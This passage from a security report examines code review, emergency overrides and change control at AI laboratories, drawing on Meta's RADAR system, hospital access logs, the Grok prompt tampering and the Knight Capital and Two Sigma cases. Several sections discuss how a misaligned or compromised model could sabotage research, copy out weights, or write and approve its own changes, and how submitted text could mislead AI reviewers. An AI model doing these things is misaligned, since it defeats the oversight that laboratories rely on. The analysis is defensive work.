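If Tian used modified scripts, approval before each run could have prevented the damage, provided the reviewer understood what the changes would do to other people's jobs. Review afterwards would also have had a reasonable chance of limiting the damage, because the alleged tampering went on for weeks and the main losses were time and computing. If a reviewer checked a tenth of runs and recognised half of the malicious ones among them, the chance of detection would be 87 per cent with one malicious run on each of 40 working days, and 37 per cent with one a week for nine weeks. In either case, ByteDance would have lost some work before anyone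 noticed.

If Tian stopped a colleague's program by typing a command, as his version of events may imply, code review would not have covered it, whether done before or after code runs. A restricted identity like those fast-path signing assigns could have blocked a script that interfered with a colleague's run, without anyone reading the script. To block the typed command as well, ByteDance would have had to apply the same limits to Tian's own user account, so that he could stop only his own jobs.

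## Trials of AI-assisted code review

An AI reviewer can read a script soon after its author submits it, at any hour, so it could remove most of the wait that makes prior approval a burden for short experiments. Companies have tested such reviewers mainly on product code. Both the results and whether a second person still reviews the code depend on how much authority the AI has.

### Three roles

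In the most cautious role, the AI comments on a change and a human colleague decides whether to approve it. The AI can also approve changes on its own, or sort them by risk so that people read only the risky ones. Companies often combine sorting and approval, but a company that sorts changes could still have someone read the low-risk ones later.

| Role of the AI | Who approves before the change takes effect | Is two-person review satisfied? |
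|---|---|---|
| Advising | A human colleague | Yes, if the colleague reads the change |
| Sorting | A human colleague, but only for changes rated risky | Only for the changes sent to a person |
| Approving alone | The AI | No. One person has seen the code if its author is human, and nobody if its author is an AI |

These answers follow SLSA's rule that both trusted people must be human. Its exemption for trusted robots would be hard to apply to an AI reviewer. A laboratory could lock down the reviewer's software, but whoever writes a change would still influence the verdict through the text they submit.

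### Advice to a human reviewer

By 2024, Google had shown with its AutoCommenter tool that an automated reviewer for four programming languages could work at a large company and win engineers' acceptance. This did not establish whether such tools save time. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) studied Beko, a home appliance maker that had added a GPT-4-based reviewer to its pull requests. The study compared 4,335 pull requests in three projects, 1,568 of which had received automated reviews.

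The average time to close a request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. It rose by more than half in two projects but fell by about half in the third, from 6 hours 6 minutes to 3 hours 7 minutes. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the tool's effect from other changes, and much of the data came from the summer, when many developers were on holiday. The study therefore does not establish that AI review slows work down, but it also does not support the assumption that it speeds work up.

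The extra time may have gone into answering comments. The tool left 3.65 comments per request, while human reviewers left about 0.3 both before and after its introduction. Authors marked 73.8 per cent of the tool's comments as "resolved", meaning they had made the suggested change. They marked another 21.3 per cent as "won't fix", the label for suggestions that were faulty or impossible to carry out. That share is the study's closest measure of false alarms. Authors had to deal with each comment before merging, so some may have chosen "resolved" just so they could merge.

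At those rates, the researcher with six runs in a day would get about 22 comments, and four or five of them would be faulty or unusable. Many of the rest would probably be about tidiness, which hardly matters in a script she will discard that evening.

A controlled trial at Tata 1mg, an Indian healthcare company, had more encouraging results. For 30 days in 2024, Khare, Saini and colleagues (*DeputyDev*, 2025) divided pull requests between a group that had an AI reviewer based on GPT-4o and two control groups. The median review took 25 minutes with the tool, compared with 46 and 47 minutes in the control groups.

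The averages are less convincing. They were 198 hours with the tool and 240 and 278 hours in the two control groups without it, a reduction of 17 or 29 per cent. But the company treated the control groups alike and their averages differed by 16 per cent, so chance could explain much of the smaller reduction. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites only the midpoint, 23 per cent, which hides the difference between the control groups.

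The Tata 1mg analysis covered 721 requests and left out the largest quarter by size. Among the rest, the benefit was clearest for changes of up to 50 lines. For changes of 201 to 500 lines, review time per line doubled relative to one control group and fell by 8 per cent relative to the other. Khare and colleagues, whose company sells the tool, did not measure whether reviewers found more or fewer faults.

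AI advice can also give the human reviewer more to read. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a Meta tool that drafts a code change in response to a reviewer's comment. In a randomised trial, reviews took over 5 per cent longer because reviewers stopped to check the drafts. Meta then showed the drafts to the code's authors and collapsed them on reviewers' screens, and a second trial found no slowdown. The tool's best model reproduced the engineer's own fix exactly in 68 per cent of benchmark cases, but authors applied 19.7 per cent of its suggestions in daily use.

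A 5 per cent increase in review time would matter a great deal to a laboratory whose reviewers are already overloaded. In the earlier example, a reviewer spends ten minutes on each script and is busy 90 per cent of the time, so a request takes 100 minutes on average, including the wait. That average would rise to 191 minutes if each review took 10.5 minutes, and fall to 29 minutes if advice from an AI cut each review to eight minutes. A laboratory should therefore measure how long its reviewers spend reading, which Beko's closure times and Tata 1mg's review times do not show.

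The models in all three studies date from 2024 or earlier. Current models would probably make fewer faulty comments, but a human approver would still need to read the change.

### Claude's part in Anthropic's reviews

In May 2025, Anthropic described using Claude in an advisory role in the repositories that contain model weights or security infrastructure. Claude supplements the review of routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, and speeds up the review of minor updates to pull requests that someone has already approved.

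Faster repeat reviews would help under a strict rule, but a short update can still be significant, which is why Chromium stopped some approvals from carrying over to new versions. It would be safest for Claude to show the original reviewer exactly what had changed since the approved version and leave the decision to that reviewer.

Anthropic did not say whether Claude could renew an approval by itself, how many faults it found or how much time it saved.

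Anthropic's later disclosures do not suggest that Claude has replaced the second person. In February 2026, humans still reviewed code before it entered the shared codebases, and the company's planned AI search of development records would take place afterward.

### Automatic approval at Meta

Meta lets software approve some changes with no human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR, which had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Meta built it because human reviewers were falling behind. Over a year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51 per cent, and AI agents accounted for over 80 per cent of the increase. The changes people submitted also doubled in length, and a shrinking share received a review within 24 hours, a strain like the one He and colleagues found at another company.

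Most changes must pass three checks. Fixed rules first exclude sensitive categories, including code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on financial reporting. A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident, and the estimate must fall below a set threshold. Finally, a language model reads the code for signs of risk, such as logic errors or exposed passwords. It accepts the change only if it finds none and rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. If a change fails any check, RADAR sends it to a person.

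The thresholds depend on who wrote the change. For human authors, the default threshold admits only the 5 per cent of changes with the lowest estimated risk. The author can then merge the change at once and have a colleague review it later. If the change also meets stricter criteria, RADAR waives that review.

AI agents doing well-defined tasks, such as removing unused code, can qualify for a looser threshold that admits the safer half of changes. To qualify, each type of task must go 60 days without an incident, and each has a daily limit on merges. Approved changes wait for a set period during which a person can reject them, but no one is required to review them.

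Meta gives the rule that generates purely mechanical edits one human review, and RADAR then accepts every edit that follows the rule without reading each one. This is close to approving a template for experiments, and it is the part of RADAR that best fits SLSA's exemption for trusted robots.

Engineers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. RADAR handles changes that Meta already expected to be safe, so these figures do not show that the AI reviews better than people do. Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging the riskiest 10 per cent of changes catches 60 per cent of those that cause incidents. The remaining 90 per cent would then cause incidents at about a thirteenth of the flagged changes' rate, whoever reviewed them.

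Meta also relaxed a risk threshold from the safest quarter of changes to the safest half and reported no loss of safety. Readers cannot check this because the paper gives only overall rates, not separate rates for before and after the threshold moved. The median time in review was a plausible 35 per cent lower than for human-reviewed changes. The paper also reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change, which is impossible because a duration cannot fall by more than 100 per cent. Adams and colleagues may have meant that human-reviewed changes took several times as long.

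Other software projects decide less formally which changes to review. In May 2025, 34 per cent of repositories with pull requests from AI agents merged all of those requests unreviewed, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). By February 2026 the share had fallen to 13 per cent. Projects that still skipped some reviews skipped them for 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests but only 25 per cent of agents' bug fixes, which suggests that developers were judging the risk themselves.

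Meta, by contrast, bars agent tasks with "test" in their names from automatic merging, so that no agent changes the testing system without human oversight. A laboratory would do well to copy this rule, because a test is a program, and one that runs alongside the model weights could read them.

### Accidental faults and deliberate harm

These studies measured delays, accepted suggestions, reversals and incidents in ordinary engineering. None planted malicious code to test whether an AI reviewer would catch it. A reviewer's good record of catching mistakes is only weak evidence that it would catch sabotage or theft, because an insider can choose a change that the reviewer is likely to pass.

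RADAR's risk score predicts production incidents, but someone who successfully copied a model's weights would cause none. RADAR also requires human authors to have suitable experience and a role in keeping a service running. These conditions make sense as a check on competence, but the sophisticated insiders whom Anthropic's ASL-3 standard leaves out of scope would easily meet them.

A language model that notices exposed passwords and broken access checks would probably notice a crude attempt to send files to an outside address. It would have more trouble spotting theft in a training script, which has to read weights and save copies of them. To tell a normal backup from a theft, the model must know which storage locations the job may use and who can read them. A laboratory could give the model that information, or enforce limits on storage and access directly instead of relying on the model's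 judgement.

An AI reviewer reads text written by the person whose code it is checking, who could use that text to mislead it. Thiergart and colleagues warn of inputs designed to compromise code review by language models, and consider the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Programmers can mislead human reviewers too, but a laboratory might use the same AI reviewer for every team, so text that misled it once could work in any team's reviews.

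False alarms are harder to manage when the AI is looking for malicious code, because such code is so rare. Suppose an AI wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless scripts at a laboratory with 3,000 runs a day. That makes 30 false alarms a day, or 7,500 over 250 working days, with perhaps one real attack in that time. A person could check 30 scripts in five hours but, like the users who approve Claude Code's commands, would probably become less careful. The laboratory could mix in scripts that its own security staff had written to look malicious. This would keep the checker alert and measure how often the AI and the checker each recognise deliberate harm, a figure missing from all the company studies.

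### When an AI also wrote the code

At a laboratory, the AI reviewer would often be reviewing code written by another AI. OpenAI's September 2026 account of research acceleration does not give the share of the company's code that agents write, but its figures on agent use suggest a heavy load for reviewers. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day through coding agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Research and infrastructure code was the agents' largest category of work in January and has grown since.

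OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday amounts to about 25 hours of agent work per researcher per day. If checking took only a tenth of that time, each researcher would spend two and a half hours a day on it. Not all of the work is code, but agents write faster than people, so an hour of their work may take longer to check than an hour of a colleague's.

The same growth makes a reviewer's errors more harmful, since a weakness in one model can affect thousands of changes. OpenAI reported that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Each intervention gives someone a chance to notice a problem. As agents need less help, review may become the only time a person looks at the code, unless an AI takes over review too.

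A second approval adds little if the reviewer misses the same faults as the author. Suppose an AI author corrects 800 of every 1,000 potential faults while writing, so that 200 reach review, and that the reviewer can recognise 800 of the original 1,000.

| Correlation between their errors | Faults the reviewer catches out of 200 | Faults that remain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 120 |
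| Complete | 0 | 200 |

With a correlation of 0.5, a reviewer that recognises 80% of all faults catches only 40% of those that reach it, because the author has already removed the ones that both find easy. A laboratory that tested its AI reviewer on faults in human-written code would therefore overestimate how well the reviewer checks a related model's code. No study described here measured this correlation. It is probably higher between two copies of one model than between a model and a person, because the copies learned from the same data.

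Human reviewers make correlated errors too, especially if they trained together or work on the same team. Two copies of a model can disagree when they have different instructions, so a fresh copy told to look for faults may find some that the author missed. The second copy is therefore useful as an extra check, but it is not equivalent to an independent person.

The correlation is more serious if the model is malicious. Thiergart and colleagues class misaligned or compromised models as a distinct form of insider threat that might sabotage research or copy themselves out, but version 0.1 of their draft contains no measures specific to such models. If the same compromised model wrote and approved a change, it could alter the code on its own, which two-person review is meant to stop any insider from doing.

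The draft's rule for network encryption suggests a partial remedy. A link between two sites must have at least two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product does not defeat both. The rule does not cover code review, but by the same reasoning a laboratory could have another developer's model review the code its own model writes. A laboratory unwilling to send its research code to a competitor could run an openly released model on its own machines. Even then, models from different developers are trained on much of the same public text and may miss some of the same flaws.

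### Choosing a role by what the code can reach

For code that can read protected weights, the evidence supports using AI reviewers only as advisers. Nobody can undo a theft, and no company has published evidence that its AI reviewer recognises code written to steal weights. The AI could also have the power to block a script, provided it cannot approve one on its own. Suppose a human reviewer and an AI each recognise half of all malicious scripts, and their errors are independent. Requiring approval from both would stop 75 per cent of those scripts, while accepting the AI's approval alone would stop 50 per cent and leave an insider with only one reviewer to mislead.

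Human reviewers still need to look for problems themselves. One Beko developer worried that reviewers would assume the tool had already reported every problem. To reduce that risk, a laboratory could send the AI's comments to the author first, as Meta did with its drafts, and show them to the reviewer only after he has recorded his own view. The author could then fix simple mistakes before the reviewer saw the script, which might also shorten the review.

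For experimental code that cannot reach the weights, an AI could reasonably sort runs or approve them alone, because the job's restricted identity limits the damage if the AI is wrong. The realistic alternative is usually no prior review. A two-minute automatic check would add 12 minutes to the researcher's day of six runs, while half-hour human reviews would add three hours. The automatic check would save time overall if it caught a fatal mistake in more than about one run in 37. The AI could also choose runs for people to read afterwards, as long as the laboratory kept a random sample chosen without the AI.

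Neither scripts nor shared libraries should carry the AI's approval with them into an environment that holds protected weights.

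## How emergency overrides are used and misused

A rule that blocks unapproved code will sometimes block an urgent repair. Suppose a fault stops a training run on 10,000 GPUs at two in the morning. An engineer writes a two-line fix, but no authorized reviewer will be awake until eight. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the wait wastes $120,000 of computing. The automatic check can also malfunction and reject all code, including its own fix. A laboratory can keep a reviewer on call at all hours, but it will probably still want a break-glass override in case the check fails.

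An insider can also falsely claim an emergency, so any override could be used to run malicious code. RAND insists that nobody be able to bypass the two-person rule at SL3 or above, which leaves little room for emergency overrides near the model weights.

### Google's two override procedures

Google provides an emergency flag on its Borg clusters for restoring a service after an outage and for deploying code when Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) has failed. The engineer submits the job with the flag and a written justification. The job can then start even if nobody has reviewed its code and the trusted build system did not produce it.

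BAB logs the job's details, the justification and a reference to a snapshot of the code. It also alerts Google's central security team and the team that owns the job's service identity. The owning team should know whether there was an outage, and the security team can step in if someone on the owning team is misusing the flag. BAB's daily checks pick up any job started this way that is still running. In its account, Google mentions no expiry time for these jobs and no deadline for reading the snapshot.

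Google also sells a version of the check to customers who run Kubernetes clusters on its cloud. Guo's *Deploy only what you trust* described the override when the product entered beta testing. An engineer adds a "breakglass" label to the deployment request, and the cluster admits the program even if it violates policy. The label appears in the audit log, where the customer's incident response team can find it, but if nobody reads the log, the override just lets engineers bypass the check. Guo mentions no requirement to give a reason, no code snapshot and no automatic alert, so a customer who wanted those might have had to add them.

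A laboratory could, for example, have the override expire after four hours and stop the job unless someone has approved its code by then. A named reviewer would read the snapshot the next working day, and the fix would need ordinary approval before anyone launched it again.

None of this would recover stolen weights, so on a cluster that holds model weights, a second person should approve the override before the job starts. An on-call security engineer may not understand the fix but can confirm within minutes that the training run has stopped. The limit on outgoing data should stay in force during the override, since repairing a training run rarely requires sending data out.

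### Routine overrides in Norwegian hospitals

Google's account does not cover how often engineers use the emergency flag. Norwegian hospitals have published much better figures on a similar mechanism. Their record systems restrict which patients' files each employee can open, but staff can override the restriction through emergency access in urgent cases, or through a general exception for legitimate work that the access rules did not anticipate. Users of the general exception typically pick a reason from a list.

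*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) analysed the access logs of one hospital record system and found that staff used the exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. Auditing the log for misuse was infeasible because it was so large and so many of the reasons were uninformative.

Hystad's 2014 master's thesis, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, summarises Rostad's figures for one month at eight hospitals. The general exception accounted for 17 per cent of all record views, while staff used emergency access only 67 times. Hystad also reports 54,096 uses of the general exception, but this number does not fit his percentages and may be a count of patients. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study, probably of the same data, in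 which about 45 per cent of users had authorised themselves to open patient records, and had opened about half of 100,000 records this way.

Hystad's own data are clearer. They cover every use of either exception at Sørlandet hospital trust in August and September 2013.

| Reason selected | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 | 30% |
| Enquiry from the patient's clinician | 6,733 | 20% |
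| Follow-up work | 4,844 | 14% |
| Document requests from public bodies, legal bodies or insurers | 4,375 | 13% |
| Enquiry from the patient | 3,091 | 9% |
| Seven other routine reasons | 4,323 | 13% |
| Emergency access | 180 | 0.5% |
| Total | 33,577 | |

Much of this use was for office work. The trust's 588 secretaries averaged 20 uses each over the two months and accounted for more than a third of the total. Senior doctors averaged fewer than eight.

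### Reasons nobody could check

The reasons in the table may not be accurate. Hystad cites a study at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, in which a third of the heaviest users of the general exception did not consciously choose a reason. Of the 17 frequent users the researchers interviewed, about half called the step irritating and the rest said they had got used to it. Staff Hystad surveyed at Sørlandet complained that the list lacked suitable reasons and that people could pick a wrong one.

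Norway's national audit office found the same weakness at four other hospital trusts in 2014. According to Riksrevisjonen's *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, the record systems accepted any word or character as a reason. None of the trusts systematically checked its logs on its own initiative, although all four had written procedures requiring it. They made a few checks, mostly when patients asked. The auditors concluded that it would be almost a matter of chance whether a trust discovered staff snooping in records.

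The volume explains much of this neglect. Sørlandet's staff used the exceptions about 550 times a day. At five minutes each, checking them all would take 46 hours a day, or nearly six full-time staff. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian thesis that simulated such audits, also found that a complete check was unfeasible at a large hospital and that checking even a few per cent would be a very large job. But the 180 emergency uses came to only three a day, which one person could check in 15 minutes. A laboratory that kept true emergencies separate from routine exceptions could review every emergency, even if it could only sample the rest.

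Software can narrow the search for improper access. In a pilot that Hystad describes, a program scored 7.3 million record views for unusual patterns and gave 150 of them especially high scores. Managers followed up 29. The pilot may well have missed people whose snooping looked like ordinary work. Twenty-nine seems few given that, in a survey by Andresen and Aasland, 17.6 per cent of 395 hospital staff admitted that they had at least once read a record without a professional reason. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the survey covered whole careers and the pilot a limited period.

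### How far the comparison holds for code

Researchers, like hospital staff, do work that is hard to predict, under access rules that someone else wrote in advance. If a laboratory's rules fit its research as poorly as the hospital rules fitted hospital work, it should expect researchers to use the override routinely.

Hospitals grant emergency access when in doubt, because a patient may die if a doctor cannot see a record. A delayed experiment rarely harms anyone, so an AI laboratory can refuse doubtful requests with less risk. It also has more reason to refuse them, since a hospital override typically exposes one patient's record, while an override on a cluster could let a program copy an entire model.

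Code is easier to audit afterwards than access to hospital records. A hospital log shows that a secretary opened a file but not why, so the auditor has to rely on her stated reason. With a code snapshot, the auditor can check what the program was written to do without relying on its author's explanation. This gives him much more evidence, though he may still miss a well-hidden theft.

The hospital evidence also contains two warnings about design. At one of the four trusts, an employee who used the general exception opened the patient's record to other staff for 24 hours. A cluster override would have the same flaw if it loosened the policy for a whole service identity, because every job under that identity could then run unreviewed code, so an override should cover only one job. Logging can also deter people from legitimate work. In Andresen and Aasland's survey, 5.1 per cent had at least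 once avoided reading information they should have read, because the log would show that they had opened it. Engineers who expect an accusation after every override may likewise wait until morning to repair a real fault.

Software teams have bypasses that resemble the hospitals' general exception more than an emergency flag. GitHub, a widely used code host, exempts a repository's administrators from its standard branch protection rules by default, so they can merge their own changes without approval and without declaring an emergency. A laboratory that counts only declared emergencies would miss these merges, so it should also compare its merged changes with its approvals.

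### How an exception becomes the rule

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how organisations come to accept departures from their own standards. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets, and by design hot gas was not supposed to damage them. Engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, analysed it, and decided that the seals had enough safety margin to keep flying. As later flights returned safely with damaged rings, the engineers came to treat more and more damage as normal.

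The night before the last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that the rings might not seal in unusually cold weather. Managers judged the evidence too weak to stop the launch. Vaughan called the long process behind this decision the "normalisation of deviance". In her account, the people involved mostly followed NASA's procedures. They recorded the damage and formally accepted the risk before each flight, but this did not prevent the disaster.

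A run of harmless overrides is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each override had a 1 per cent chance of causing serious harm, there would still be an 82 per cent chance that 20 in a row would cause none. The evidence is even weaker for overrides involving model weights, because a successful theft may go unnoticed.

Deadlines are an obvious way for misuse of emergency overrides to start at a laboratory. A team uses the override the night before a model release because its reviewer has gone home, and nothing goes wrong. Before the next release, the team again leaves its final changes until late, and someone immediately suggests the override. By the third release, the schedule may allow no time for review. The team can truthfully cite a deadline each time, but it created the shortage of time itself.

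Standing exceptions can drift in the same way without anyone making a new decision. Google's account doesn't mention an expiry date for its approved exceptions, and a project may change completely while its exception stays in force. Anthropic listed having fewer exceptions and bypasses among its goals in May 2025, but reducing them takes continuing work if nobody has to renew them. If exceptions ended after 90 days unless their owners reapplied, someone would at least have to look at them again.

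Approving changes without reading them is the hardest of these habits to detect, because the log records each approval as a proper two-person review. A laboratory could therefore report no overrides while its reviewers read almost nothing. A reviewer who approves one trivial change unread and hears of no problem has a reason to do the same with the next.

### The change to Grok's prompt

At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, someone changed the instructions given to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that Grok's responses that week included controversial theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries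 to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's statement, which said that the change had circumvented its code review process for prompts.

The person bypassed review when there was no emergency, and xAI did not explain how. They may have had administrator privileges, or the review may have been a custom that no system enforced. Under a policy like Google's default, a prompt that nobody had submitted would not have run unless someone used the emergency flag, which triggers alerts.

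xAI announced additional checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change, and promised round-the-clock monitoring, as Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial* reported. Only the additional checks could prevent another unreviewed change. Monitoring could shorten the next incident. Publication helps only if the published prompt is the one in use, and even then readers see a change after someone has made it.

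Two months later, a congressional task force wrote to xAI about antisemitic output from Grok and asked which of the promised checks the company had put in place (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office).

The incident came to light because Grok gave strange answers in public. Although it involved a product's instructions rather than model weights, it shows that a review process at a frontier laboratory can fail to stop an unreviewed change from reaching users.

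### Measuring overrides

A laboratory can learn a lot from a few monthly counts. In the invented figures below, 3,000 jobs a month run on clusters that require reviewed code, and a fifth of them belong to an interpretability team.

| Measure | Interpretability team | Other teams | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 600 | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| Overrides | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| Overrides per thousand jobs | 60 | 5 | 16 |
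| Overrides reviewed within a day | 18 (50%) | 12 (100%) | 30 (63%) |
| Overrides by people who used four or more | 27 (75%) | 0 | 27 (56%) |
| Overrides that repeat an earlier reason | 24 (67%) | 2 (17%) | 26 (54%) |
| Open standing exceptions | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Age of the oldest exception | 60 days | 400 days | 400 days |

The overall rate of 16 per thousand describes neither group well, because the interpretability team uses overrides 12 times as often as its colleagues. A few people account for most of the team's overrides, but this does not show that they are careless. Suppose that in all 24 cases with repeated reasons, the researcher needed a measurement the approved interface does not offer. Security staff could add that operation to the interface once, after a proper review. If this removed all 24 overrides, the team's rate would fall from 60 to 20 per thousand and the laboratory's from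 16 to 8.

The other teams look better than they are because jobs that start under a standing exception do not count as overrides. If the 400-day-old exception let 300 of the month's jobs start without review, the laboratory ran 348 unreviewed jobs, or 116 per thousand. The monthly report should therefore list the number of jobs admitted under each exception alongside the exception's age.

The share of overrides reviewed within a day should be calculated from all overrides, including those that nobody ever reviewed. An average review time would leave those out, so a laboratory could score well by reviewing the easy cases quickly and ignoring the rest. At half an hour each, the 48 overrides in the example would take 24 hours a month to review, so this laboratory could review all of them rather than rely on a sample that would miss some.

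Hospital experience supports looking for faults in the rule first. Rostad and Edsberg used the informative reasons in their log to start working out how staff could get the same access without an exception. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), concluded that access rules should follow the process of care, which changes quickly and is often unpredictable. Some overrides had nothing to do with anyone's judgement. In one situation Rostad identified, a patient was on the ward but wrongly registered in the administrative system, so the staff treating him could not open his record. A researcher who changes teams before anyone updates her permissions would have the same problem.

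Adding reasons to a menu is a poor substitute for changing the rule, because it makes the log more accurate without reducing the number of entries to check. Rostad recommended six new standard reasons, and the system at Sørlandet later offered equivalents for four of them. Staff there still wanted more reasons and still used the exceptions hundreds of times a day.

Changing the rule can also go wrong. Sørlandet gave staff broader permanent access than it had wanted to, partly because staff found the exceptions cumbersome. Broader access reduces overrides by letting more people in without having to give a reason. Near protected weights, a laboratory would do better to add a reviewed operation or put another reviewer on call.

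Even where overrides are routine, some may be misuse. A thief can give the same reason as everyone else, and his job will be one of many. Reviewers should therefore still read the snapshots from frequent users while the laboratory fixes the rule.

Setting a target for the override rate would be risky, because people can meet it by bypassing the controls in other ways. The Norwegian auditors found staff at two of the four trusts borrowing each other's logins, which the log records as normal access under the wrong name. Researchers could similarly ask a friendly colleague to approve scripts without reading them. If overrides fall sharply in a month when the rules and staffing have not changed, the laboratory should check how long reviewers spend on each approval.

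## Change control at quantitative trading firms

Quantitative trading firms use computer models to decide what to buy and sell, and they resemble AI laboratories more closely than hospitals or open-source projects do. A firm can lose its advantage if a competitor copies its models. Its researchers test an idea by changing a model and rerunning it on past market data. Once the model is trading, a mistake in its code or settings can cost millions of dollars within minutes.

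Two quantitative trading firms have had large, well-documented failures of change control, the procedures for approving and recording changes to a system. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 after an incomplete software installation. Two Sigma repaid clients $165 million after an employee allegedly altered its models in secret for almost two years. Two Sigma is the closer match to an AI laboratory because the changes were to researchers' models, while Knight's failure involved the software that carried out customers' orders.

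### Knight Capital's eighth server

The fullest account of Knight's failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission settlement order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares at the time.

On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to open a new programme for small investors' orders. Knight had written new code for its router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. It also reused the order setting, or flag, that had once switched Power Peg on.

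Technicians began installing the code in stages on 27 July, and one technician missed one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg. That function had once counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 without retesting Power Peg, so the server kept sending orders.

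The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion short. Its eventual loss was about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled." Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. While the router was still trading, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which set off Power Peg there too. An AI laboratory would also be tempted to respond to a fault by restoring the last version that worked, but that version may be dangerous with newer settings.

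Reviewing the new code would probably not have prevented the loss, because the new code worked. The problem was that nobody had verified what was running on the eighth server. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have caught the error. Software could do the same check by comparing the fingerprint of the program on each server with the approved one. Google's daily check of running jobs would catch such an error only if the policy required the current version, because old code may also have passed review.

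Installing the code in stages didn't help either. Customers could not use the new programme until 1 August, so no order with the reused flag reached the eighth server during the earlier stages. A staged release reveals a fault only if someone uses the new function at each stage.

Knight also had no limit that could stop the router. The unwanted trades collected in an internal account with a $2 million position limit, but exceeding that limit did not block further orders. Knight's positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at the limit would have triggered almost immediately. Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen that sent no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

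Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, which was much smaller than its trading loss. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Two Sigma's parameters

Two Sigma manages about $85 billion. According to the Hindustan Times' *A Hedge-Fund Billionaire's Two Bitter Wars*, its researchers, called modelers, design the trading models, while engineers build the systems that carry out the trades. A model's behaviour depends on both its code and its parameters, which are the numbers the code reads. Two Sigma kept some models' parameters in a database.

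In January 2025 the SEC said that Two Sigma had waited four years to fix weaknesses that its own staff had raised. Mint's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says* reports that staff had warned that many employees had unfettered access to a database. An employee with that access could alter a live model without approval. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties to settle the case.

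The SEC then sued a former modeler, Jian Wu. *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (SEC, 2025) alleges that he secretly manipulated at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. Two Sigma believed the models were producing new forecasts, but the changes allegedly made them copy the forecasts of its other models. As a result, the firm bought and sold securities in different amounts and concentrations than it intended.

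A simplified model shows how one number could do this. Let N be a model's new forecast, E the forecast of an existing model and w a parameter between 0 and 1. The model's output is

(1 − w)N + wE

The model contributes something new when w is 0 and is a copy of another model when w is 1, but its code and the code's fingerprint are the same in both cases. If a firm divided its money equally among ten such models and one became a copy of another, the share that depended on the copied forecast would rise from 10 to 20 per cent.

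Prosecutors have also charged Wu with fraud. According to *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, he changed his models' parameters after the firm had approved and released them. He allegedly also tested the models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, and received about $23 million in pay for the year as a result. When the firm discovered the scheme, he allegedly made further changes to hide the earlier ones.

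These allegations are unproven, and Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced them in September 2025. In a December 2023 court filing, he blamed the losses on Two Sigma's "abysmally weak controls" and reckless investment decisions. He said researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the SEC's case against the firm supports his complaint about weak controls. If the practice was as common as he claimed, a dishonest change would have looked like routine maintenance, just as a dishonest override can go unnoticed where exceptions are tolerated.

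### Approving the settings as well as the code

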